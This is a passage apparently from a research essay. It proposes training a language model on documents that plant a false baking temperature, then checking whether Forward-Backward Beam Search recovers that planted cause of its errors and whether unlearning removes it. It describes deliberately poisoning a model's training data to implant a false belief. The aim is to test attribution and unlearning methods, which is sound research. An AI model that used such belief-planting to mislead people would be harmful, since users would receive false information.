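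Researchers could learn more about natural errors by using planted falsehoods to test the methods for finding spurious beliefs. They could train a model on the 450 °F documents, collect its wrong answers about oven settings and bakery costs, and run Forward-Backward Beam Search on them without telling the people who read the explanations what the falsehood was. If the search usually returned the false baking temperature, and rarely returned it for errors the model made before the training, we would have more reason to trust the sentence about gyrfalcons. If it returned a different plausible reason each time, it would have failed on errors whose cause we know. Researchers could also use the model to test unlearning, since removing the planted claim should restore the right oven setting and leave unrelated mistakes unchanged.
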